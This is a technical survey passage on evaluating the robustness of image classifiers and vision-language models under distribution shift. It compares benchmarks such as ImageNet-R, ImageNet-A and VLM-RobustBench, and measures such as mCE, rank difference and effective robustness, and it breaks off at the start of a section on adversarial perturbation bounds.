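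### Drawings, renditions and repainted photographs

The instructions for collecting the original ImageNet excluded paintings and drawings. For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, looked for such images by searching Flickr for class names together with words such as "cartoon", "origami" or "tattoo". Paid workers picked out the correct images, and graduate students checked them. The 200 classes have many renditions and few near-duplicate classes among them, because similar breeds such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers are hard to tell apart in cartoons.

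ImageNet-R has only 200 of ImageNet's classes, which makes the task easier, so the fair comparison is with ordinary ImageNet photos of the same classes. ResNet-50's error is 7.9% on those photos and 63.9% on ImageNet-R, a gap of 56 points. The gap alone can mislead, since an adversarially trained network had a smaller gap (43.5 points) but higher error than ResNet-50 on both sets (25.1% and 68.6%).

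Like ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R is a weaker test for models trained on web images. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Instagram, the source of a billion training images for one of their models, contains renditions.

ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes but only one kind of rendition. ImageNet-R includes some line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so good results on both sets are not fully independent evidence.

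Stylized-ImageNet repaints each photograph in the colours and brushwork of a randomly chosen painting while roughly keeping the layout of the scene. Each image has a clean counterpart, unlike those in ImageNet-R. A low score can mean that the network relied on texture or that the repainting destroyed a feature such as a beak or a wheel. Many researchers also train networks on stylised images, and for those networks the set no longer tests an unfamiliar condition. The test for shape bias differs from Stylized-ImageNet because it takes each image's texture from a specific other class instead of a random painting.

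### Photographs with known conditions

Images from web searches differ from ImageNet in many ways at once. ObjectNet's designers tried to avoid this by asking workers to photograph household objects using a specified room, rotation and viewpoint. Of its 313 classes, 113 overlap with ImageNet, and only these can test an ImageNet classifier. Kar and colleagues point out that this approach is realistic but takes a lot of manual work and does not extend to existing datasets. A drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ObjectNet also can't be attributed to viewpoint alone, because the objects, cameras and homes differ too, so comparing viewpoints within ObjectNet is more informative.

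Hendrycks and colleagues used photo metadata to build StreetView StoreFronts, a dataset of 20 types of business that tests the effects of year, camera and country separately. The training images were taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a new camera system, and each test set changes only the year, the camera or the country. Error rates roughly doubled on images from France, while the camera and year made less difference. None of the augmentation methods they tried helped much with the change of country. Architecture, shop design and probably language all change with the country, so the test can't identify which of them caused the extra errors.

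### ImageNet-A and selection by a model's errors

ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs of ImageNet classes that ResNet-50 misclassified, although people can usually recognise the object. According to Wang and colleagues, later work traced many of the errors to large, unusual backgrounds and produced ImageNet-A-plus, a version with less background.

This method of selection makes ResNet-50's score close to zero whatever its general ability. Suppose networks A and B each classify 600 of 1,000 difficult photos correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If a researcher keeps only the 400 photos that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B about 60%, although they were equally good on the full collection. Real networks share many errors, so B would score less than 60%, but it would still appear better than A.

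Scores on ImageNet-A therefore depend partly on how much a model's errors resemble ResNet-50's. This is a particular problem for ablations. If accuracy rises from 0% to 3% after someone replaces ResNet-50's activation function, the new function may not have helped, because retraining the unchanged network from a different random start would probably also raise the score. Comparing two models that weren't used to select the images is fairer, though it still favours the one less like ResNet-50.

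### Object detection and segmentation

A detector has to find each object, draw a box around it and name it, so its answer can be partly right. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely a predicted box matches the true one. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Average precision also accounts for missed objects and false alarms. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, the main score is average precision averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, and its usual score is the IoU averaged over classes.

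COCO-C and Cityscapes-C apply ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at five severities to the validation images of COCO and of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. Let $P_{c,s}$ be the model's score, such as average precision, on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The mean performance under corruption is

$$\mathrm{mPC} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{c,s}$$

The relative performance under corruption divides this by the score on clean images:

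$$\mathrm{rPC} = \frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

Higher is better for both, and neither involves AlexNet. The second, rPC, is the percentage of the clean score that a detector keeps under corruption, so it can rank detectors differently from the first. If detector A scores 40 on clean images and 20 under corruption, its rPC is 50%. Detector B, with scores of 30 and 18, has a higher rPC of 60% but still performs worse than A under corruption.

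Both scores combine missed objects, wrong classes and misplaced boxes in one number. Elastic transformation can also make the labels slightly inaccurate, because it moves parts of the picture but not the true boxes or pixel labels. A model may then lose points for correctly locating a displaced object.

Kar and colleagues tested segmentation under occlusion, which ImageNet-C does not include. In 3D scans of rooms, they moved a virtual camera so that furniture hid more and more of the target object, and they recorded how the IoU changed. For the better of two models, predictions for a fridge stayed the same until half of it was hidden, while those for a couch got steadily worse, a difference that an average over objects would not show.

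### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about images in text, but it can sometimes guess the answer from the question alone, which complicates any measure of visual robustness. *VLM-RobustBench* therefore also tests the models on each question without its image. It has 42 corruptions at three severities and seven on-off changes, such as turning the image upside down, making 133 conditions. In the main comparison, nine models with publicly available weights answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which depends heavily on the image, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which requires more specialist knowledge and reasoning.

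The visual gain is the accuracy that a model owes to the image:

$$\mathrm{VG} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{no image}}$$

The relative corruption error (RCE) is the share of this gain that a corruption removes:

$$\mathrm{RCE} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{VG}}$$

On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-30B answers 90.7% of the questions correctly with the image and 43.0% without it, a visual gain of 47.7 points. The strongest "upsample" corruption, which enlarges the image, lowers its accuracy by 29.4 points, which is 62% of the visual gain (the RCE). Across the nine models, the visual gain averages 46.7 points on MMBench and only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro.

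The RCE and the mCE can rank models in opposite orders. On MMMU-Pro, InternVL3.5-8B has a better mCE than Qwen3-VL-4B (89.1% against 98.9%, where lower is better), mainly because it answers more questions correctly on clean images. But corruption removes 16.5% of its visual gain on average, while Qwen3-VL-4B scores slightly higher with corrupted images than with clean ones. Qwen3-VL-4B gains only 7.1 points from having the image, so there is little gain for corruption to remove.

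A few corruptions also lowered scores by far more than the average. Most mild corruptions on MMBench reduced a model's score by no more than one point, but the strongest enlargement reduced it by 26 to 34 points and the strongest elastic transformation by over 23. *VLM-RobustBench* attributes such losses to the way these models divide images into patches. But enlarging a picture does not in itself remove information, so the way each model resizes or crops its input may matter as much.

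Turning the image upside down lowered the score by 10.3 points, inverting its colours by 10.1 and mirroring it by 6.9. Some of these losses may come from the scoring, which keeps the original answers. For example, mirroring an image changes the correct answer to a question about left and right.

### Does severity predict difficulty?

On MMBench, glass blur at the lowest severity lowered the models' scores by 8.1 points on average, while the strongest darkening lowered them by 1.6. *VLM-RobustBench* concludes that visual severity is a weak predictor of difficulty. This is clearly true between corruptions, because "low" glass blur and "high" darkening are not on a common scale. The severity levels in ImageNet-C are not comparable across corruptions either.

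The evidence is mixed within a single corruption type. The table gives the rank correlation between severity and accuracy loss (1 means perfect agreement) and the share of cases in which a stronger setting reduced accuracy less than a weaker one.

| Question set | Rank correlation | Cases out of order |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.71 | 30.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.34 | 56.1% |

If severity had no effect, three different losses would be out of order five times in six, or 83% of the time. Severity therefore predicts difficulty fairly well on MMBench and poorly on MMMU-Pro. Chance probably explains some of the disorder on MMMU-Pro, where one question is worth 0.19 points and most losses are small. A different sample of 532 questions could put the severities in another order. The benchmark's designers fixed all random seeds and took the reversals to be real behaviour of the models, but fixed seeds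 only make a result repeatable.

Glass blur is a more convincing exception. For the Qwen3-VL models, the loss on MMBench fell from 7.0 to 5.6 to 4.1 points as severity rose, and the InternVL3.5 models showed the same pattern. According to the published settings, only the width of the blur changes with severity. Glass blur also swaps neighbouring pixels, and a wider blur may smooth over the jagged edges this creates. If so, the pattern is due at least as much to the severity scale as to the models.

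### Clear images with distracting content

Distract-Bench tests whether a model can ignore clearly visible but irrelevant content, which none of these corruptions tests. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* They built it by adding true but irrelevant content to the images of existing questions without changing the correct answer. People designed 100 examples, GPT-5.5 and an image generator produced more in the same way, and experts checked every image and kept 506.

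Distract-Bench reveals a difference between models that does not appear under ordinary corruptions. On six general question sets, Qwen2.5-VL-7B retained 84.5% of its accuracy under corruption, and OpenVLThinker, a version of the same model trained to reason at length, retained 84.8%. On Distract-Bench, the original retained 92.1% and OpenVLThinker 84.4%. All five reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-VL retained less of their accuracy on Distract-Bench than the original did.

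### Corruptions for a particular use

*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* describes DeepBench, which chooses corruptions to suit a stated use, since a hospital has no reason to test an X-ray classifier on snow. The user describes the images and their setting, and the language model GPT-4o selects corruptions from a fixed list. The developers ran each request ten times and took a majority vote. GPT-4o chose cloud cover for satellite images, for example, and never chose rain for medical ones. Its choices agreed with the developers' own lists of obviously suitable and unsuitable corruptions, which makes them plausible but does not show that they match the defects of real scanners or satellites.

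The first comparison covered CLIP and two similar models, SigLIP and ALIGN, in six domains. CLIP ViT-L/14 is the baseline, with a score of 1.00 on every measure. It had the best mCE in all six domains, although ALIGN came close in driving with 1.05. On the driving images, ALIGN changed its answers less often than CLIP (a relative flip rate of 0.91), but the rise in its error relative to its clean error was 10.39 times CLIP's. Such a large ratio suggests that CLIP's error barely rose, and dividing by a number near zero makes any other model look fragile.

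The flip rate needs no labels, which is useful where expert labeling is expensive. In this comparison it had a strong negative correlation with accuracy, between −0.79 and −1.00.

A second comparison, between versions of CLIP, also uses ViT-L/14 as the baseline, with a score of 1.00, but the model's clean accuracy on medical images is 85% there, compared with 97% in the first comparison. The two comparisons apparently used different variants of the model, so their scores are not on the same scale.

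### Models that output embeddings

Many vision models now produce an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs use for classification, search or depth estimation. An embedding doesn't include a predicted class to mark as right or wrong, so *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* proposes measuring how far the embedding moves when the image changes.

Take an image, apply one kind of perturbation at several settings $k$ from a set $\mathbb{K}$, and let $v_k$ be the embedding of each copy, scaled to length 1. The set includes the unaltered image. The simplest score uses the widest angle between any two copies:

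$$\mathcal{R}_{\cos} = \frac{1-\min_{k_1,k_2\in\mathbb{K}}\cos(v_{k_1},v_{k_2})}{2}$$

A higher value means less robustness. The paper requires five properties of any such score $\mathcal{R}$:

- It lies between 0 and 1.
- Adding more settings never lowers it, so $\mathcal{R}(\mathbb{K}_1)\le\mathcal{R}(\mathbb{K}_2)$ whenever $\mathbb{K}_1\subseteq\mathbb{K}_2$.
- It is 0 if every copy has the same embedding as the original image.
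- It is 1 if the embeddings of some group of copies add up to zero, meaning that they point in directions that cancel out.
- It does not change if the whole embedding space rotates.

The angle score lacks the fourth property. For example, three embeddings in a plane, 120 degrees apart, add up to zero, but the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so their score is $(1+0.5)/2 = 0.75$, not 1. A score based on the straight-line distance between embeddings has the same defect because it is the square root of the angle score.

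The alternative is DivergenceRadius, the radius $r$ of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings. If its centre is $c$, every embedding satisfies

$$\|v_k-c\|^2 = 1 - 2\,v_k\cdot c + \|c\|^2 \le r^2$$

Averaging over a group of embeddings that add up to zero removes the middle term and leaves $1+\|c\|^2\le r^2$, so $r$ is at least 1. A ball of radius 1 around the origin contains every embedding, so $r$ is also at most 1. This score has all five properties.

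The practical advantage seems small, because embeddings never spread out that far in the experiments and the two scores led to the same conclusions. For ImageNet photos under JPEG compression, the average radius was 0.084 for CLIP ViT-L/14 and 0.038 for DINOv2 ViT-L/14, a model trained on images without text. Under defocus blur, DINOv2 had the larger average radius, at 0.146 compared with 0.108 for CLIP.

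Accuracy on perturbed images fell roughly linearly as the radius grew, so the radius can help predict a classifier's accuracy. The prediction is imperfect. CLIP's radius was largest under defocus blur, which reduced its accuracy by 8.3 points, but glass blur reduced its accuracy more. Comparisons between models are even less certain, because the same movement reduces accuracy more in a model that places different classes close together.

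Embeddings, like predictions, can be stable but useless. When the researchers fine-tuned CLIP to bring the embeddings of perturbed copies together, they therefore added a second term to the training objective to keep the embeddings of clean images near their original positions. Without that term, robustness improved but accuracy on clean images declined.

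## How should models with different clean accuracy be compared?

Networks that do better on clean images usually do better on altered ones too. So if a new component raises accuracy in fog by five points, it may have made the network more robust, or just better at recognising vehicles in any weather. Researchers use at least six measures to compare networks, which treat clean accuracy so differently that they can rank the same two networks in opposite orders.

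### Drops and ratios

Let $a$ be a network's clean accuracy and $a'$ its accuracy on altered images. The simplest measure is $a'$ itself, which makes no allowance for clean accuracy. The absolute drop is $a-a'$, and the retention rate is $a'/a$, the counterpart of a detector's rPC. Relative mCE applies the idea of a drop to ImageNet-C. In the notation used for the mCE, the relative corruption error of model $f$ is

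$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\bar E^f_c-E^f_{\text{clean}}}{\bar E^{\text{AlexNet}}_c-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Relative mCE is the mean of this ratio over the 15 corruptions, usually multiplied by 100.

The table compares four invented networks on one corruption. The baseline stands in for AlexNet. The last network predicts the same class for every image, so it is correct on one image in a thousand.

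| Measure | Baseline | A | B | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 56.5 | 70 | 80 | 0.1 |
| Accuracy on corrupted images (%) | 20 | 40 | 45 | 0.1 |
| Absolute drop (points) | 36.5 | 30 | 35 | 0 |
| Retention rate (%) | 35 | 57 | 56 | 100 |
| Corruption error | 100 | 75 | 69 | 125 |
| Relative corruption error | 100 | 82 | 96 | 0 |

B does better on corruption error because it makes fewer mistakes on the corrupted images (55% against 60%), but A does better on relative corruption error because its error rises by 30 points and B's by 35. B is still the better choice for the motorway camera because it is more accurate in both conditions.

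The constant network has the best possible drop, retention rate and relative corruption error because it has almost no accuracy to lose. Low clean accuracy can also improve these scores for real networks, as it does for the adversarially trained network with the small gap on ImageNet-R.

Retention also depends on the accuracy of random guessing. In a task with two equally common classes, guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a model that falls from 60% clean accuracy to 50% retains 83% of its accuracy, while one that falls from 95% to 50% retains 53%.

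Based on Hendrycks and Dietterich's error rates, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of about 105. It makes far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its error rises slightly more relative to AlexNet's. Relative mCE also weights the corruptions more unequally than mCE does. AlexNet's error rises by 13.0 points under brightness and 48.8 under impulse noise, so a one-point improvement under brightness counts almost four times as much as one under impulse noise, compared with 1.6 times in mCE.

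### Rank difference

Some researchers compare each network with a large collection of others instead of a single baseline. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) ranked 1,174 networks from timm, a public library of trained vision models, by accuracy on ImageNet. They then added Gaussian noise to the images and ranked the networks again. The rank difference is the second rank minus the first, so a negative number means the network moved up.

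Their argument for this measure assumes that accuracy falls roughly in a straight line as the noise gets stronger. If network $i$ starts at $p_i$ and loses $k_i$ points per unit of noise strength $\tau$, then networks $i$ and $j$ have equal accuracy at

$$\tau^{*}_{ij}=\frac{p_i-p_j}{k_i-k_j}$$

Beyond that strength, the network with the smaller $k$ has the higher accuracy. A network's rank difference is therefore the number of networks that have overtaken it minus the number it has overtaken. For A and B above, with the tested corruption as the unit of strength, the crossing point is $(80-70)/(35-30)=2$. A would match B only at twice the tested strength, where both would have 10% accuracy. At the tested strength, none of the four invented networks changes rank, so all have a rank difference of zero and A's smaller drop does not affect its score.

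The measures give sharply conflicting results for three real networks from the same study. All are ViT-B, the medium-sized vision transformer, with 224×224 inputs. They share the AugReg training recipe and were trained on ImageNet-21k before ImageNet, but they cut the image into patches of different sizes.

| Patch size (pixels) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under noise (%) | Drop (points) | Retention (%) | Rank, clean → noisy | Rank difference |
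|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.8 | 73.5 | 12.3 | 86 | 145 → 118 | −27 |
| 16 | 84.5 | 71.2 | 13.3 | 84 | 257 → 192 | −65 |
| 32 | 80.7 | 65.3 | 15.4 | 81 | 719 → 392 | −327 |

The network with the smallest patches is the most robust by accuracy under noise, accuracy drop and retention, but the least robust by rank difference. Kim and colleagues conclude from comparisons of rank difference that larger patches improve robustness to Gaussian noise.

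The disagreement comes from the other networks in the collection. Those that ranked 657th and 748th under noise scored 54.9% and 51.3%, so the patch-32 network needed only about 52% or 53% to stay in 719th place, and it scored about 13 points more. The patch-8 network needed nearly 73% to stay 145th and scored 73.5%. Rank difference therefore favors the patch-32 network because it did much better under noise than others with similar clean accuracy. Some of this advantage may depend on which networks it is compared with, since those around rank 719 probably include many smaller ones trained on ImageNet alone.

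Starting rank also matters, because a network in 145th place can climb at most 144 places, however robust it is to noise. Kim and colleagues warn against reading much into the absolute value of a rank difference and compare pairs of similar networks instead. This doesn't fully solve the problem when the paired networks start hundreds of places apart. In their controlled experiments on ResNet-50, Kim and colleagues compare accuracy under noise directly.

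### Effective robustness

Effective robustness is a network's accuracy under a shift minus the accuracy expected of networks with the same clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues motivate it with two models, one whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. They want to call the first more robust, even though its accuracy on the shifted set is slightly lower, because the second started with much higher clean accuracy.

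The expected value comes from a trend fitted to many ordinary models. Plotted directly, accuracy under shift cannot follow one straight line over the whole range, because both accuracies must stay between 0 and 1. The usual remedy is the logit, $\operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer and has no upper or lower limit. The fit finds the slope $w$ and intercept $b$ that best predict the logit of shifted accuracy from the logit of clean accuracy $x$. Converting the prediction back into an accuracy gives the baseline function

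$$\beta(x)=\operatorname{expit}\big(w\operatorname{logit}(x)+b\big),\qquad \operatorname{expit}(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and the effective robustness of model $f$ is

$$\rho(f)=a'(f)-\beta\big(a(f)\big)$$

Suppose the trend has a slope of 1 and passes through the baseline in the invented example. The baseline's odds of a correct answer fall from 56.5:43.5 to 20:80, a factor of 5.2. With a slope of 1, every ordinary network's odds fall by this factor. A's odds of 70:30 would become 0.45, an expected accuracy of 31.0%. A scores 40%, so its effective robustness is +9.0 points. B's expected accuracy is 43.5%, and its effective robustness is +1.5 points. The constant network's is less than +0.1 points, so it no longer looks like the best of the four.

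Using odds also changes how the networks in the patch-size series compare. Noise divided the odds of a correct answer by 2.18, 2.21 and 2.22 for patches of 8, 16 and 32 pixels. If the trend for this noise had a slope of 1, the three networks would be almost equally robust. The rank figures suggest a steeper trend, which would make the patch-32 network the most robust.

A positive score does not make a change worthwhile, since the change might lower both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, $\tau(f')=a'(f')-a'(f)$, which is the plain gain in shifted accuracy when a change turns model $f$ into $f'$. If the original model lies on the trend, the two scores are connected:

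$$\rho(f')=\tau(f')+\Big[\beta\big(a(f)\big)-\beta\big(a(f')\big)\Big]$$

The bracketed term is the fall in expected accuracy caused by a loss of clean accuracy, and it can be large. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which scores a network on the worst of several neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. They lost less accuracy between frames than expected from their clean accuracy, but they still got fewer of the worst frames right than ordinary networks did.

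### How well the trend fits

Taori and colleagues fitted the trend to the 78 of their 204 models that had standard training. Clean accuracy predicted accuracy on natural shifts well, with a share of variation explained ($r^2$) of 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet and 0.83 for a set of frames from YouTube videos. Most methods meant to improve robustness left a model close to the trend on these sets.

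The main exceptions were some models trained on much more data. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had −0.23. A network with an effective robustness of zero still loses accuracy under the shift, because the trend itself lies well below equal accuracy on the two sets, whereas people do about equally well on both.

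A network has a separate effective robustness for each shift. Among the models with non-standard training, effective robustness on corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the search to more than 3,000 trained models and to satellite images, wildlife photos and rendered objects. They used the probit transformation, which behaves much like the logit. The linear fit was very close for CIFAR-10 models on a new version of the test set ($R^2=0.997$) and on foggy images (0.990). Even models that are not neural networks, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests, fell on the same lines. Training for longer, changing the settings or using anywhere from 1% to 80% of the training images moved a model along the line but not off it. An ablation that changes only these factors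 will therefore usually change accuracy under shift without changing effective robustness.

### Why there should be a line at all

Miller and colleagues derive the line from a simplified model. Each image is a point in $d$ dimensions, and the two classes $y=\pm1$ form round clouds centred on $\mu y$ with spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$. Its accuracy is $\Phi\big(\theta^\top\mu/(\sigma\|\theta\|)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the probit $\Phi^{-1}$ of its accuracy is the expression in brackets.

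Now let the shift move the centre to $\alpha\mu+c\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and multiply the spread by $\gamma$. Substituting these values gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(a')=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a)+\frac{c}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any classifier chosen independently of it, so the last term is close to zero. Every such classifier therefore lies near one line of slope $\alpha/\gamma$.

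The calculation also indicates when the linear trend should fail. Extra training data may contain information about $\Delta$, which would let a model rise above the trend. A shift that changes the shape of the clouds, not just their size, can break the trend. Miller and colleagues tested this second prediction on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise. Ordinary Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, while natural images vary much more in some directions than in others. The linear fit was poor for ordinary noise ($R^2=0.44$) but good for noise with the same pattern of variation as the images ($R^2=0.93$). This agrees with the theory, although real networks and images are far more complicated than the theoretical model.

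In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) compare the mistakes of 66 ImageNet models. A weaker model was rarely right where a stronger one was wrong. The probability of this was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs. They prove that accuracies on the original and shifted data must lie near a line if stronger models correctly classify nearly everything that weaker ones do and the shift is not too large.

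The shift must be small, and the better networks must be correct on the images that the weaker ones get right. Both conditions are necessary. Take three networks with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, each correct on every image that the weaker ones get right. A large shift could change their accuracies to 50%, 90% and 90% if it made images that only the two better networks recognise four times as common. In another example, the shift is no larger than the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, but the networks make their mistakes independently. Their accuracies become 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, so the first network overtakes the second.

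### Objections to the trend

In 2020, one reviewer of the paper by Taori and colleagues accepted that robustness measures should control for accuracy but saw no evidence that a logit fit was the best way to do it. The reviewer also asked what to do with a future dataset that the line did not fit, and which original model to use for relative robustness when the change is an entirely new architecture. The paper also did not compare its scores with mCE or relative mCE. Another reviewer agreed that the fit might not be optimal but said that it predicted well on every set except ImageNet-A, and that a dataset on which it failed might be interesting for that reason.

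The images in ImageNet-A were chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra percentage point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues fitted two line segments that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy. With a single line, this effect of the selection would have looked like a difference in robustness.

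The choice of models for the fit can decide the result even when the line fits well. In the invented example, suppose a different collection of networks gave a line with a slope of 1.5 that still passed through the baseline. The expected accuracies would rise to 37.6% for A and 57.5% for B, so A's effective robustness would fall from +9.0 to +2.4 and B's from +1.5 to −12.5. The risk is greatest for networks much more accurate than those in the fit, since their expected accuracy is an extrapolation. Among real networks tested on the wildlife photos, those first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained on wildlife alone.

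For some shifts, no line usefully relates accuracy on shifted images to clean accuracy. Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from several hospitals and tested them on images from a new one. Networks with 95% accuracy on images from the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, to 95% on those from the new hospital. We would learn little about any of these networks by subtracting a fitted value from such scattered results.

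Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases in which higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy under shift. In such cases, the common practice of keeping only the models with the best clean accuracy discards the most robust ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to break the usual positive trend.

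A good overall fit can also hide groups of images with the opposite trend. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded which of many models classified each shifted image correctly. They then searched for the subset on which accuracy correlated most negatively with accuracy on familiar data, and checked the result on models not used in the search. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 over all images but −0.60 over a subset containing 77% of them, so models that were more accurate on the familiar hospitals tended to be less accurate on that subset.

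A search through so many possible subsets is likely to find some negative correlation, so finding one is weak evidence on its own. But the size of the X-ray subset and the check on new models make chance an unlikely explanation. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and the images that models most often got wrong showed only a weak correlation. It is less clear what the selected images have in common. One group of findings around the lungs appeared in 68% of them, compared with 61% overall. In PACS, a set of photos, paintings and sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the shifted images.

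These results matter most for spurious correlations, cues that work on the training images but not elsewhere, such as daylight in photos of a particular animal. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular test sets with a clear upward trend lack the kind of shift that would penalise the use of such cues. A network could therefore have good effective robustness on these test sets and still depend on daylight.

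### Models trained on different data

Effective robustness assumes that one test set, usually ImageNet, resembles the training data of every model. But CLIP and similar models train on captioned images from the web, and many have never trained on ImageNet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that the choice of reference set can then reverse the result. It compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned Flickr photos, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the reference was a test set drawn from YFCC.

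The reason is that a model does relatively badly on a reference set unlike its training data. Its expected accuracy under shift is then too low, and ordinary performance looks like robustness. Shi and colleagues correct for this with two reference sets, one for each source of training data. If $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on them, the expected accuracy is

$$\beta(x,y)=\operatorname{expit}\big(w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b\big)$$

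On the logit scale this is a plane instead of a line. To fit the plane, they also trained models on mixtures of the two sources, which gave many different combinations of $x$ and $y$.

The improvement was largest for models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned web images. The line, which used only ImageNet as a reference, explained 22% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-R, while the plane explained 98%. Averaged over four shifted test sets, effective robustness fell from +5.96 points to almost exactly zero for the LAION models and rose from −5.05 to −0.02 for the ImageNet models.

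A second predictor always improves a fit to the same data, so models left out of the fit provide a better test. Adding the second predictor reduced the average effective robustness of downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION from 22.6 points to 1.3. These models still had an advantage of 7.5 points on ImageNet-R, but small deficits on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

A score near zero means that a model's accuracies on ImageNet and on familiar web images together predict how well it performs under these shifts, not that web data is useless against them. If the web images include drawings, accuracy on them may already reflect some of the ability that ImageNet-R is meant to test. The method of Shi and colleagues also requires knowing each model's training data, so it can't be used on models whose developers keep that data private.

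### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Which network will make the fewest mistakes in these conditions? | Accuracy on altered images, or mCE | It credits general accuracy as well as robustness |
| How much will this network lose when conditions change? | Absolute drop or retention rate | A weak network has little to lose |
| Does its error rise more than a fixed reference model's? | Relative mCE | Corruptions that barely affect the reference dominate |
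| Does it hold its place in a given collection? | Rank difference | The result depends on the collection and the starting rank |
| Does it beat networks with the same clean accuracy? | Effective robustness | The trend may be loose, or the reference set unfair |

If both versions of the network in an ablation have the same clean accuracy, all these measures rank the version with more correct answers on any one corruption first, apart from possible ties. If the change affects clean accuracy, readers can calculate the drop and the retention rate when a paper reports clean and corrupted accuracy for both versions. With only a relative score, they can't tell whether a network is more robust or had less accuracy to lose.

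## How is robustness to worst-case perturbations measured?

An adversarial test searches for a change to each image that harms the performance of the network being tested, whereas a corruption suite uses the same images for every network. The adversarial score therefore depends on the quality of the search as well as on the network. If the search finds nothing, the network may be robust, or the search may have missed a damaging change.

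### Perturbation limits

Every test limits the size of the change $\delta$ to $\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$. Each pixel has three colour values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the norm determines how their changes add up:

- The $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest single change, usually has a limit of 4/255 on ImageNet, so every value may move by up to 4 of the 255 brightness steps.
- The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes.
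- The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and $\ell_0$ counts how many values change at all.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. An $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 lets an attacker change one value by half its range, or all of them by about 2.3/255 of their range. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value by up to 8/255 of its range. Each limit allows some changes that the other forbids, so robustness to one does not guarantee robustness to the other. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated testing tool, reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points between norms for ten leading CIFAR-10 networks.

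The meaning of a perturbation limit also depends on image size. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same images to several resolutions and attacked networks at each one. At higher resolutions, the attacks needed less distortion to reach a given success rate. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of large images or the design of the networks.

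### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The true robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every permitted change:

$$R(\epsilon)=\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every } \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon\big)$$

There are far too many possible changes to try them all. An attack $A$ returns one altered image $A(x)$ within the limit, and researchers measure

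$$\hat R_A(\epsilon)=\mathbb{P}\big(f(A(x))=y\big)\ \ge\ R(\epsilon)$$

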